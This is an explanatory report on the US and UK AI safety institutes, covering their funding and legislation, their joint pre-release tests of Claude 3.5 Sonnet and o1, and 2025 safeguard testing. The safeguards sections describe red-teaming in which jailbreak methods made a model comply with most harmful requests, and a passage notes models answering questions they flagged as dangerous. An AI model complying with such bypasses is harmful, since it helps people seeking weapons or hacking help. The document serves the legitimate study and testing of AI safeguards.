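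Transformer considers the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. The centre also gets help from companies. Under a February 2025 research agreement, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, worked with the centre on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, a subject the government chose.

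Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

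Transformer reported signs that the British institute's larger budget produces better results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers choose what to include and CAISI may have found weaknesses that it reported privately or that the government classified.

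Neither institute has a basis in statute, so their legal standing is similar. But the British institute has had a steadier position inside government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI since then.

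In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters relayed a report in which a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring more prominence and money. In the dispute over Mythos that year, the centre had technical knowledge but little say. Officials who work in the White House may be harder to ignore, but they may also be less free to report an unwelcome result.

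### The bills in Congress

Because the centre exists by a secretary's decision, another secretary could rename it again, shrink it or close it. Members of Congress have proposed establishing it in law.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is the more ambitious text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would formally establish the centre and provide $100 million for it, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would appoint the director, under wording taken from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

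The draft would also give the centre a role close to that of a regulator. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire an independent auditor certified by the centre to check their compliance. They would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported in July that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats thought its three-year override of state laws on AI development was too broad. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it and were instead trying to pass parts of it as separate bills.

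One of these is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte introduced on 18 June. It would write the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, he did so because House rules did not allow the bill to exceed a $20 million ceiling set by the committee in charge of spending.

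The act would also commission a study of whether the centre should move out of NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business can conflict with testing companies' products. In the meantime, the centre would continue much as it does now, with more stability and a little more money, and would still depend on agreements with developers for access to their models.

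The House science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to the committee's record. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no later action in its June 2026 entry. To become law, the bill must pass both the House and the Senate before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

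## The joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

In October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The upgrade kept the name of the model Anthropic had launched in June, but it was better at programming and could operate a computer by reading screenshots and moving the cursor. On 19 November the institutes published a short summary, titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a technical report of nearly 50 pages. Neither institute had previously published detailed results from a pre-release test.

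### How the institutes ran the test

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests in biology, hacking, AI development and safeguards, and discussed with each other their methods and how to interpret the results. Their technical report describes their access as "limited" in time but does not give its length.

Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and read the records of the model's actions. They looked for failures caused by the test setup, such as a confusing instruction or a broken tool, and fixed the problems. Then they ran the full set of tasks, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings. They sent initial findings to Anthropic before the release.

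Real users have months to make the same repairs, so a test that skipped them would make the model look weaker than it is. Some faults appeared only in the full run, when UK AISI found that its Python tool was timing out and that its instructions omitted the target computer's name. Fixing them raised the scores, and UK AISI thought that further improvements might be possible. It also gave the model credit for correct answers submitted in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous.

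For comparison, the institutes ran many of the same tests on three models that were already public: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They had tuned their software mainly for the two Sonnets. This made them less likely to overlook a dangerous jump in ability, but the tuning could also explain part of the new model's lead over OpenAI's models. They gave every model the same number of attempts, without adjusting for differences in price.

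Anthropic also gave US AISI a helpful-only version of the model, which the institute used to grade answers in the safeguard tests because an ordinary model might have refused to read them. The institutes said they tested the release version and did not describe using the helpful-only version to measure abilities. If the release version refused a hacking exercise, the refusal would have counted as a failure.

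### The agent loop and repeated attempts

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, in a simple loop:

1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything the model has done so far.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes one action, such as a command to list the files on a computer.
3. The software runs that command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and returns to the first step.

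The loop ended when the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For hacking tasks, the testers added Ghidra, a program from the US National Security Agency that helps analysts work out what software does when they have only its compiled form.

An agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt, so for hacking tasks the institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 52% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

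Extra attempts help less when some tasks are easy for the model and others are beyond it. In the American hacking test, the upgraded Sonnet solved 26.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 32.5% within ten. If its chance had been 26.5% on every task, it would have solved about 95% within ten attempts. It solved nine of the 40 tasks in at least nine of its ten attempts and never solved 27, so extra attempts helped mainly with the four it solved less reliably.

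### The scores

| Test | Size | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench hacking tasks (US), Pass@10 | 40 tasks | 32.5% | 35% (June Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK), Pass@10 | 29 tasks | 90% | 82% (June Sonnet) |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK), Pass@10 | 14 tasks | 36% | 29% (June Sonnet) |
| MLAgentBench, improving AI models (US), average score | 9 tasks | 57% | 48% (June Sonnet) |
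| Software engineering (UK), average success | 6 groups of tasks | 66% | 64% (June Sonnet) |
| Machine learning (UK), average success | 2 groups of tasks | 5% | 0% (June Sonnet and GPT-4o) |
| General reasoning (UK), average success | 6 groups of tasks | 47% | 35% (GPT-4o) |

These scores are now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute reported that by late 2025 the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks on average and were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

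### Biology

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge, so the testers would have learned little from a further gain on those tests. LAB-Bench questions require more work, such as finding the fault in an experimental procedure.

The institute chose five of the eight categories:

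- 600 questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences
- 33 on cloning, which here means planning how to cut and join pieces of DNA
- 108 on laboratory procedures
- 181 on figures in research papers
- 244 on tables in research papers

It considered the first three the most relevant to risk because they cover the core skills of laboratory work with biological agents.

The benchmark's creators had also given the questions to human experts with PhD-level training. The experts could use outside tools for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with standard biology packages for those questions.

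The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning, procedures and figures, and about as well on tables. On the sequence questions, it did slightly better than the experts and better than the comparison models, but it needed tools to do so and scored well below the experts without them. Much of the work in these questions is computation, which a short program does more reliably than a language model working from the text alone. On cloning, the tools made no clear difference. Testing the model only through a chat window would have placed it below expert level in every category except tables.

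The narrow win over the experts is less certain because of how US AISI scored skipped questions. The experts could decline to answer a question, while the models had to choose. To make the results comparable, US AISI scored each skipped question as if the expert had guessed at random. But a biologist who is unsure can often rule out one or two options and beat chance. The method therefore probably understates what the experts could have scored, perhaps by enough to remove a small gap.

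US AISI tested only ordinary research skills and did not ask about biological weapons. Skill with DNA sequences could help someone modify a pathogen, but many other steps are involved, and the model was weak at some of them, such as troubleshooting procedures. The institute wrote that studies of people doing real laboratory work with a model's help would better show its effect.

### Hacking

Cybench, the American test, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each challenge comes with the time the first human team took to solve it, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

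The upgraded Sonnet solved nine of the 11 challenges that the first human team had finished within 11 minutes. Neither it nor any comparison model solved any of the 16 that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes. More steps would probably not have helped much, since cutting the step limit from 100 to 50 lowered its average success rate by less than one percentage point.

On this test, the new model solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%), while the June Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%). Those two models each solved two of their 14 challenges only once in ten attempts. US AISI treated the models as equal within the margin of error.

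UK AISI chose 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that its staff and outside experts wrote privately. Reviewers graded each by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The new model solved nearly all the non-expert tasks and five of the 14 apprentice tasks, one more than the June Sonnet. GPT-4o solved about half of the non-expert tasks and no apprentice tasks. All the models failed the three tasks on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that reviewers rated at practitioner level or above.

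The new model improved most clearly on non-expert-level tasks that involved exploiting a known type of weakness. It solved 82% of the 17 tasks, while the June Sonnet solved 59%. The new model failed all eight tasks at apprentice level or above that required planning or carrying out an attack in several stages, but UK AISI had not designed the test to cover this skill fully and drew no strong conclusion from the result.

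British experts returned to three of the failed tasks to see whether the model could succeed with a little human help. They gave it hints or redirected it when it got stuck. In one task, the model consistently found two of three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the critical one, even with hints. In another, it failed to produce a working attack even after the experts supplied the right strategy and a partly written program. In the third, it found every device on a network and drew up a correct plan but could not carry it out.

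These three cases are better evidence of a real limit than the automated scores, because the experts had removed some of the obstacles that make a capable model fail a test. But three tasks are a small sample, and the experts had little time. UK AISI did not test several skills that attackers use, including deceiving people and writing malicious software, and had no tasks at the level of state hackers.

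A model may have seen the solutions to public challenges in its training data. The new model did slightly worse on the private tasks, which is consistent with that possibility. UK AISI thought the private results gave some evidence that its broad conclusions would hold anyway.

### AI development

The institutes tested the model's skill at AI development because models that help build better models could speed up progress in the whole field, and because a harmless model could help someone build a harmful specialised one.

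In MLAgentBench, the American test, an agent must improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. One task is to improve a program that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs. US AISI dropped four of the 13 original tasks, where the agent would have spent much of its time getting a first version to work. It gave each model five attempts at the remaining nine, and most attempts took less than four hours.

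The tasks use different units, such as accuracy or words processed per second, so US AISI converted every result to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

If the starting program identifies 60% of animals correctly and the best human entry identifies 90%, an agent that reaches 75% scores 50%. The institute scored any result worse than the starting program's as zero and any result better than the best human entry's as 100%.

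The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%. The institutes reported the June Sonnet's average as 48% in their summary but 46% in their detailed results. GPT-4o averaged about 22%, and US AISI did not report a score for o1-preview. The upgraded Sonnet had the best average on six of the nine tasks, but it scored only 10% on making a language model run faster, compared with 47% for the June version. US AISI did not consider the upgraded model's overall lead over the June version statistically significant.

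The British test had 14 groups of tasks, more than half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The tasks ranged from answering questions with a web browser to repairing faulty Linux servers, and each took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. The new model's clearest gain was in general reasoning. In software engineering it led the June Sonnet by two percentage points, but did worse in three of the six groups.

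UK AISI staff also read some of the attempts. In a task that required writing an efficient program to remove duplicates from a million sentence pairs, the new model tried more approaches than the other models, instead of repeating a failed one. But it did not test its programs on a small sample first, as a human engineer probably would. The scores are somewhat uncertain because UK AISI did not run some tasks the planned number of times and may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

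TIME slightly overstated the finding when it reported in January 2025 that the model was better than any other the institutes had tested at software tasks that might accelerate AI research. The model did have the highest averages in both institutes' tests, but its lead was smaller and less certain than TIME's wording suggests.

### Safeguards

US AISI tested publicly known methods of bypassing the model's safeguards and found that, with variants of these methods, the model complied with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI used both public and private methods and concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes said that research had shown similar weaknesses in other public AI systems.

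Several of the weaknesses had already existed in the June Sonnet, and UK AISI found that methods it had used on that model worked on the upgrade without changes. The institutes did not say whether anyone had told Anthropic about these weaknesses between June and October, so it is unclear whether the company had failed to fix them, chosen not to, or not known about them.

The institutes tested only the safeguards built into the system, not other measures a company can take against misuse, such as closing the accounts of people who break its rules. They noted that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and differs between companies and countries. For these reasons, they declined to draw conclusions about the overall risk from the model.

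Figures in Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, released with the model, suggest that the company had made the upgrade more willing to answer in general. On one set of toxic requests, with no special effort to get around the safeguards, it correctly refused 89.2%, compared with 96.4% for the June version. It also wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless requests, down from 11.0%. Most customers would welcome fewer wrong refusals, but reducing them may also have made the model refuse fewer toxic requests.

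Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the institutes tested separate filters in 2025 that the company had built to block such attacks.

### What the institutes held back

UK AISI also tested the model's abilities in biology, but US AISI and UK AISI wrote only that the British institute was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gave no reason. Earlier that month, UK AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had explained in *Our First Year* that the institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A detailed account of which steps towards a biological weapon a model can and cannot help with would be useful to someone trying to make one.

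But a one-line conclusion would reveal much less, and the public did not get one either. The American results do not supply that conclusion, because US AISI did not examine weapons risks. The technical report shows that the model was good with DNA sequences, but does not include British experts' judgment of whether it would help a terrorist.

The institutes did not publish most of their private hacking tasks or the details of their attacks on the safeguards. This is easy to justify, since publication would have helped attackers and let developers train their models on the tasks. The institutes also kept the length of the testing period secret, which is harder to justify. Without knowing it, outsiders cannot judge how much weight to give the tasks the model failed.

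The published accounts do not describe any changes Anthropic made in response to the tests, though it may have made some. In May 2026 Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the British institute, told The Star that companies try to fix the problems it finds and "report something back to us". In its document at release, Anthropic stated that the two institutes had tested the model and that METR had assessed it independently, but gave none of the institutes' findings. For four weeks, customers could learn that governments had tested the model but not that its safeguards had done badly.

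### Measurement or approval

US AISI and UK AISI opened the technical report with a disclaimer that nobody should treat their results as an indication of whether a system "is safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and warned that an updated version of the model might perform differently.

This caution is justified because the testers covered a few subjects in a short time and spent far less on each task than a person would charge to do it. Users with more time and money could probably get the model to do more. How much harm the model does also depends on things no test of it can measure, such as how many people want to misuse it and what other obstacles they face. The AI Safety Institute had already said in February 2024 that it gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy.

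Given the disclaimer, nobody can cite the report as proof that the model is safe or that it should have been withheld. The second claim was more tempting in this case, because the institutes had reported that the safeguards failed most of the time and Anthropic had released the model anyway.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that in any other industry, a company would recall a key product that failed key safety tests and delay later versions until they could pass. It called the combination of dangerous abilities and weak safeguards "terrible", citing the results on DNA sequences. It also noted that people generally regard Anthropic as more careful than its competitors, which raises the question of what less careful companies release.

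The institutes held that they had measured the model, not approved it. Before the report came out, Ilott and Leung had written that such tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. The tests were meant to give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". On this view, the institutes had done their job once they reported their findings to Anthropic and the public.

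Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections only once a model has certain dangerous abilities. The company judged from its own tests that the upgrade had none of them, which gave it a reason to go ahead with the release. If that judgement was right, an attacker who got past the safeguards would have gained fairly little. The institutes' hacking results support it to some extent, since the model failed almost every task above apprentice level. Holding the upgrade back would also have left the June version on sale, which had several of the same weaknesses.

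The company's judgement is harder to check in biology, where the potential harm is greatest, because the British findings that could have confirmed or contradicted it are not public. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the company's own assessment.

The comparison with a product recall is also flawed because there was no standard for the model to fail. A car fails a crash test when it misses a limit that a regulator set in advance. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute had only begun to identify thresholds, the specific abilities that should trigger action when a test detects them. Nobody had decided what share of harmful requests a model could answer and still go on sale. The institutes could report a poor result, but neither they nor Anthropic had agreed what should happen next.

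Setting such a limit is difficult for an institute that needs the companies' cooperation. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this concern is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. A developer that expected a bad result to delay its launch would have a reason to withhold its next model.

Both sides of the argument looked to legislation. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to give the American institute a basis in law, and Ilott and Leung expected the British government to do the same for its institute. They called this a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Neither institute had a basis in law by late 2026. The institutes used the same method again for their December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1, this time without a section on safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

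## The joint test of OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The second joint test by US AISI and UK AISI covered OpenAI's o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. They used nearly the same tests as for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months earlier. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concluded that o1 performed largely on a par with models already on sale, apart from some extra ability in hacking challenges that involve cryptography. This conclusion is hard to apply to the released o1 because the tests were small and the institutes had an early version with technical faults.

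### The scores

The comparison models were GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench hacking tasks (US), Pass@10 | 45% | 35% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK), Pass@10 | 79% | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK), Pass@10 | 46% or 36% | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
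| MLAgentBench, improving AI models (US), average score | 48% | 49% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| Software engineering (UK), average success | 50% | 67% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| Machine learning (UK), average success | 2% | 2% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| General reasoning (UK), average success | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

The table has two figures for o1 at apprentice level because US AISI and UK AISI gave 46% in the summary of their technical report but 36% in its detailed results. The lower figure is probably correct, because they also used it in the announcement, which they last updated in February 2025. They counted 13 tasks at this level, and six out of 13 is 46%. No whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%, but five out of 14 does, and the October test had 14. The two models' results therefore probably differed by a single task.

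### Sampling error with 40 tasks

o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench tasks within ten attempts, and the best comparison models solved 14. To see how much this lead means, suppose the 40 tasks are a random sample from a much larger supply of similar ones. Another 40 would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how far the score would typically move. For a model that solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, the institutes' method gives:

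standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*N* − 1))

The standard error for o1 is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 8.0 percentage points. For a model that scores 35%, it is 7.6 points. A conventional 95% interval spans about two standard errors either side of the score, so o1's true score on the larger supply could plausibly be between 29% and 61%.

If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. The 10-point lead would be smaller than its standard error, and the interval would run from about −12 to +32 points.

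However, the scores are not independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. A batch with many easy tasks raises both scores, and this shared luck cancels out in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for this paired comparison:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors, and *r* is the correlation between their results across tasks. The more the models agree on which tasks are hard, the smaller the error. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra testing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison in general.

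US AISI did not report a paired standard error, but readers can calculate it from the task-by-task Cybench results it published. o1 solved all 14 tasks that either of the best comparison models solved, plus four more, and all three models failed the other 22. The correlation between o1's results and those of each comparison model is about 0.8, which cuts the standard error of the difference from 11 points to about 5. The resulting interval runs from about 1 to 19 points and just excludes zero.

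That is still fairly weak evidence, because the whole lead comes from four tasks. If two equally good models disagree on four tasks, the chance that the same model wins all four is 2 × (½)⁴, or one in eight. The usual formula for confidence intervals makes the result look firmer because it assumes a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that these intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

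The tasks may also resemble one another. Cybench takes all 40 from four competitions, and a model that suits one competition's style may do well on many of that competition's tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on other tests. For 40 programming tasks, taking ten from each of four software projects increased the typical error by about 10% compared with choosing tasks at random. For 100 school mathematics problems, using ten variants of each of ten templates made the error about three and a half times as large as using 100 different templates. Qiu did not study Cybench, so the size of the effect on its scores is unknown.

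All of this concerns how o1 would do on similar tasks in general. It is easier to establish that o1 did better on these 40 tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, distinguishes between these two measures and notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of tasks but not on similar tasks in general.

o1 was the only model to solve three of the tasks, all in cryptography. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, which can hardly be luck when the other four models never solved it. It solved another in three attempts and the third only once. A model with a 10% chance per attempt fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so another model could have had the same ability on that third task without showing it.

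By the headline percentages, o1 did worse than the upgraded Sonnet in the British hacking test and better in the American one, but the British result is no firmer than the American. If there were 29 tasks at the non-expert level, as in October, o1 solved 23 and the upgraded Sonnet 26. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, about the size of the gap itself. UK AISI considered o1 within the margin of error of the best comparison models. It did not publish full results for each task, so outsiders cannot do the paired calculation.

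### Biology

US AISI used the same five sets of multiple-choice questions as in October. o1 did worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory procedures and figures, and about as well on questions about tables. As with Sonnet, software tools helped considerably with the sequence questions but made little difference on the cloning questions.

US AISI then asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and scored its most frequent answer. On this measure, o1 matched the experts. A user could do the same at little cost, so the single-answer score understated how useful the model might be. But the cloning set has only 33 questions, and the expense kept the institute from repeating the exercise on the 600 sequence questions.

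It also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests the models had benefited from eliminating wrong options. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379. The test counted these as failures, though a laboratory worker might find them good enough.

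US AISI said it remained uncertain how these abilities translated into real risks. UK AISI again withheld its own biology findings.

### AI development

o1's average score on MLAgentBench was almost the same as those of o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet. When US AISI counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, o1 came first with 81%, ahead of o1-preview with 78%, a gap well within the margin of error.

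The older models' scores had shifted much more than that since October. The upgraded Sonnet fell from 57% to 49%, and the June Sonnet from just under 50% to 30%. On one task, making a language model run faster, the June Sonnet fell from 47% to 3%. The models were the same, so the change must have come from chance or the set-up. US AISI had raised the number of attempts from five to ten, and it limited each attempt to 100 messages and two hours of tool use. The institutes acknowledged that their error bars do not reflect how much results would change with a different agent design.

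Some of the British error bars are misleading for another reason. In one software exercise, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that steals users' access keys. UK AISI reported o1's success rate as 30% with an error of zero. The error was zero because the formula counts only variation between tasks, and the exercise had a single task, attempted ten times. The 30% is still a rough estimate, based on three successes.

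### An early version with faulty tool use

o1 was newer than the upgraded Sonnet and, by OpenAI's account, better at reasoning than its predecessors, yet it scored 17 points lower on software engineering. One likely reason is that the version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. In an agent test, a reply in the wrong format wastes a step or loses the whole attempt, however good the model's plan was.

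The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they made more repairs and reran all the tests. But UK AISI had corrected serious errors in its software-engineering agent by testing it with the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o, and did not tune it further to raise scores. This may have favoured those two models.

Several results fit this explanation. In an exercise where the model must detect when its tools return wrong answers, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview. UK AISI ran 10,000 attempts per model, so sampling error cannot account for the gap. Extra attempts also helped o1 more than the other models. On UK AISI's shorter tasks, o1 averaged 55% on a single attempt, compared with 60% for o1-preview, but 84% within ten attempts, compared with 80%. Occasional formatting failures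 would produce this pattern, but so would greater variation between attempts.

METR also tested an early version and had similar trouble. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed weaker than a model already on sale. After METR adapted the scaffolding, o1 did better than that model had with simple scaffolding, and about as well as humans given two hours per task. OpenAI (2024) reported METR's estimate that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on. A developer could supply that information in a short document, which might improve a test more than several extra days of access.

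o1 also scored below o1-preview in OpenAI's own hacking tests. Given 12 attempts per task, o1 solved 13% of university-level challenges and 13% of professional ones, compared with 25% and 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

The version the institutes tested also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. This probably made it better suited to evaluating capabilities, but it means the results do not show how readily the public version would help an attacker.

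### Applying the results to the released model

US AISI and UK AISI did not say exactly which checkpoint they had tested. They made no claims about other versions and warned that one better optimised for tool use might score higher on many tests.

OpenAI ran its own tests of dangerous abilities on a near-final checkpoint and most of its other safety tests on the version released on 5 December. It argued that the checkpoint results still applied to the released version because the underlying model was the same and later training had brought only incremental improvements, including better following of formats and instructions.

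This argument is persuasive for knowledge, which a little extra training on formatting is unlikely to change much. It is less persuasive for agent tasks, because formatting problems had partly held the early version back. If the released model followed formats better, it could probably carry out more attacks successfully with the same skill. The published agent scores are therefore better read as a minimum for the released o1 than as an estimate of its ability.

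The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, made a similar objection to OpenAI's own tests. He argued that a developer deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper limit on its abilities, while OpenAI's results gave only a lower limit. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Mowshowitz hoped that the two institutes had fully tested the released version, but their report a few days later showed that they had not.

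### The transcript review

Reading a transcript of what a model did can help show whether it failed because of a broken tool or a lack of skill. For the American hacking test, specialists from US AISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, reviewed transcripts from o1 and the comparison models. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on how the models' strengths and weaknesses might matter in real operations.

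These opinions could be more useful than the scores. An NSA analyst might notice that an attempt the automated test had marked as a failure included a step that would save a real attacker days of work. But the institutes published only the subjects of the review, not its findings. The report does not reveal whether the experts thought o1's failures came from its tools or its abilities, or whether the cryptography results worried them. Some of their views may have been too sensitive to publish, though an opinion on how realistic a set of public puzzles is seems safe to share.

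### Publication after release

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1. The public received information more slowly:

- **5 December:** OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT with a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests.
- **17 December:** OpenAI began offering developers a newly trained version of o1.
- **18 December:** US AISI and UK AISI published their results.
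- **19 December:** OpenAI added a passage to the system card explaining which checkpoints it had tested.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) says that the two institutes tested a version of the model. It leaves out their results but includes findings from two private testing groups, METR and Apollo Research. The institutes may not have finished their report, but customers would have learned more from even a short summary than from the mention of a test.

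The 13-day wait was shorter than the four weeks for the upgraded Sonnet, but OpenAI had already begun to replace the model by the time the report appeared. The 17 December version came with function calling, a standard way for a model to operate external software, so it probably had fewer of the problems with tools that the testers had worked around. OpenAI wrote in *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) that the new version maintained the frontier capabilities it had evaluated in the system card. However, a footnote to the card states that it does not cover the 17 December version.

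Neither OpenAI nor the institutes described any effect of the government tests on the release. OpenAI's internal safety group rated o1 medium risk overall and low risk for hacking, and the company's rules allowed it to release models rated medium or below. OpenAI based that rating on its own tests and did not say whether the group had seen the institutes' findings.

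## Tests of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

In 2025 the British and American institutes spent months testing the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies changed their products because of their findings. The testers attacked a prototype, the company's engineers fixed it, and the testers attacked it again. In 2024 the institutes had tested a nearly finished model once, shortly before its release. The work with Anthropic began as consultations and grew into a partnership that gave the institutes access at several stages of a model's development.

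Safeguards had also become more important. In 2024 both companies had judged that their models lacked the most dangerous abilities, so a weak safeguard did limited harm. By May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone with basic scientific training obtain a weapon of mass destruction. In July OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. The case for releasing either product therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

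### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main new defence was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of language models that filter what users type and what the main model answers. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for most harmful questions in a subject. Someone trying to make a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful.

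Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic builds the filters:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A helpful-only model writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques.
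4. Engineers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second scores an answer while the main model is still writing it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more requests from students and scientists. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early, strict version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. A later version refused over 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

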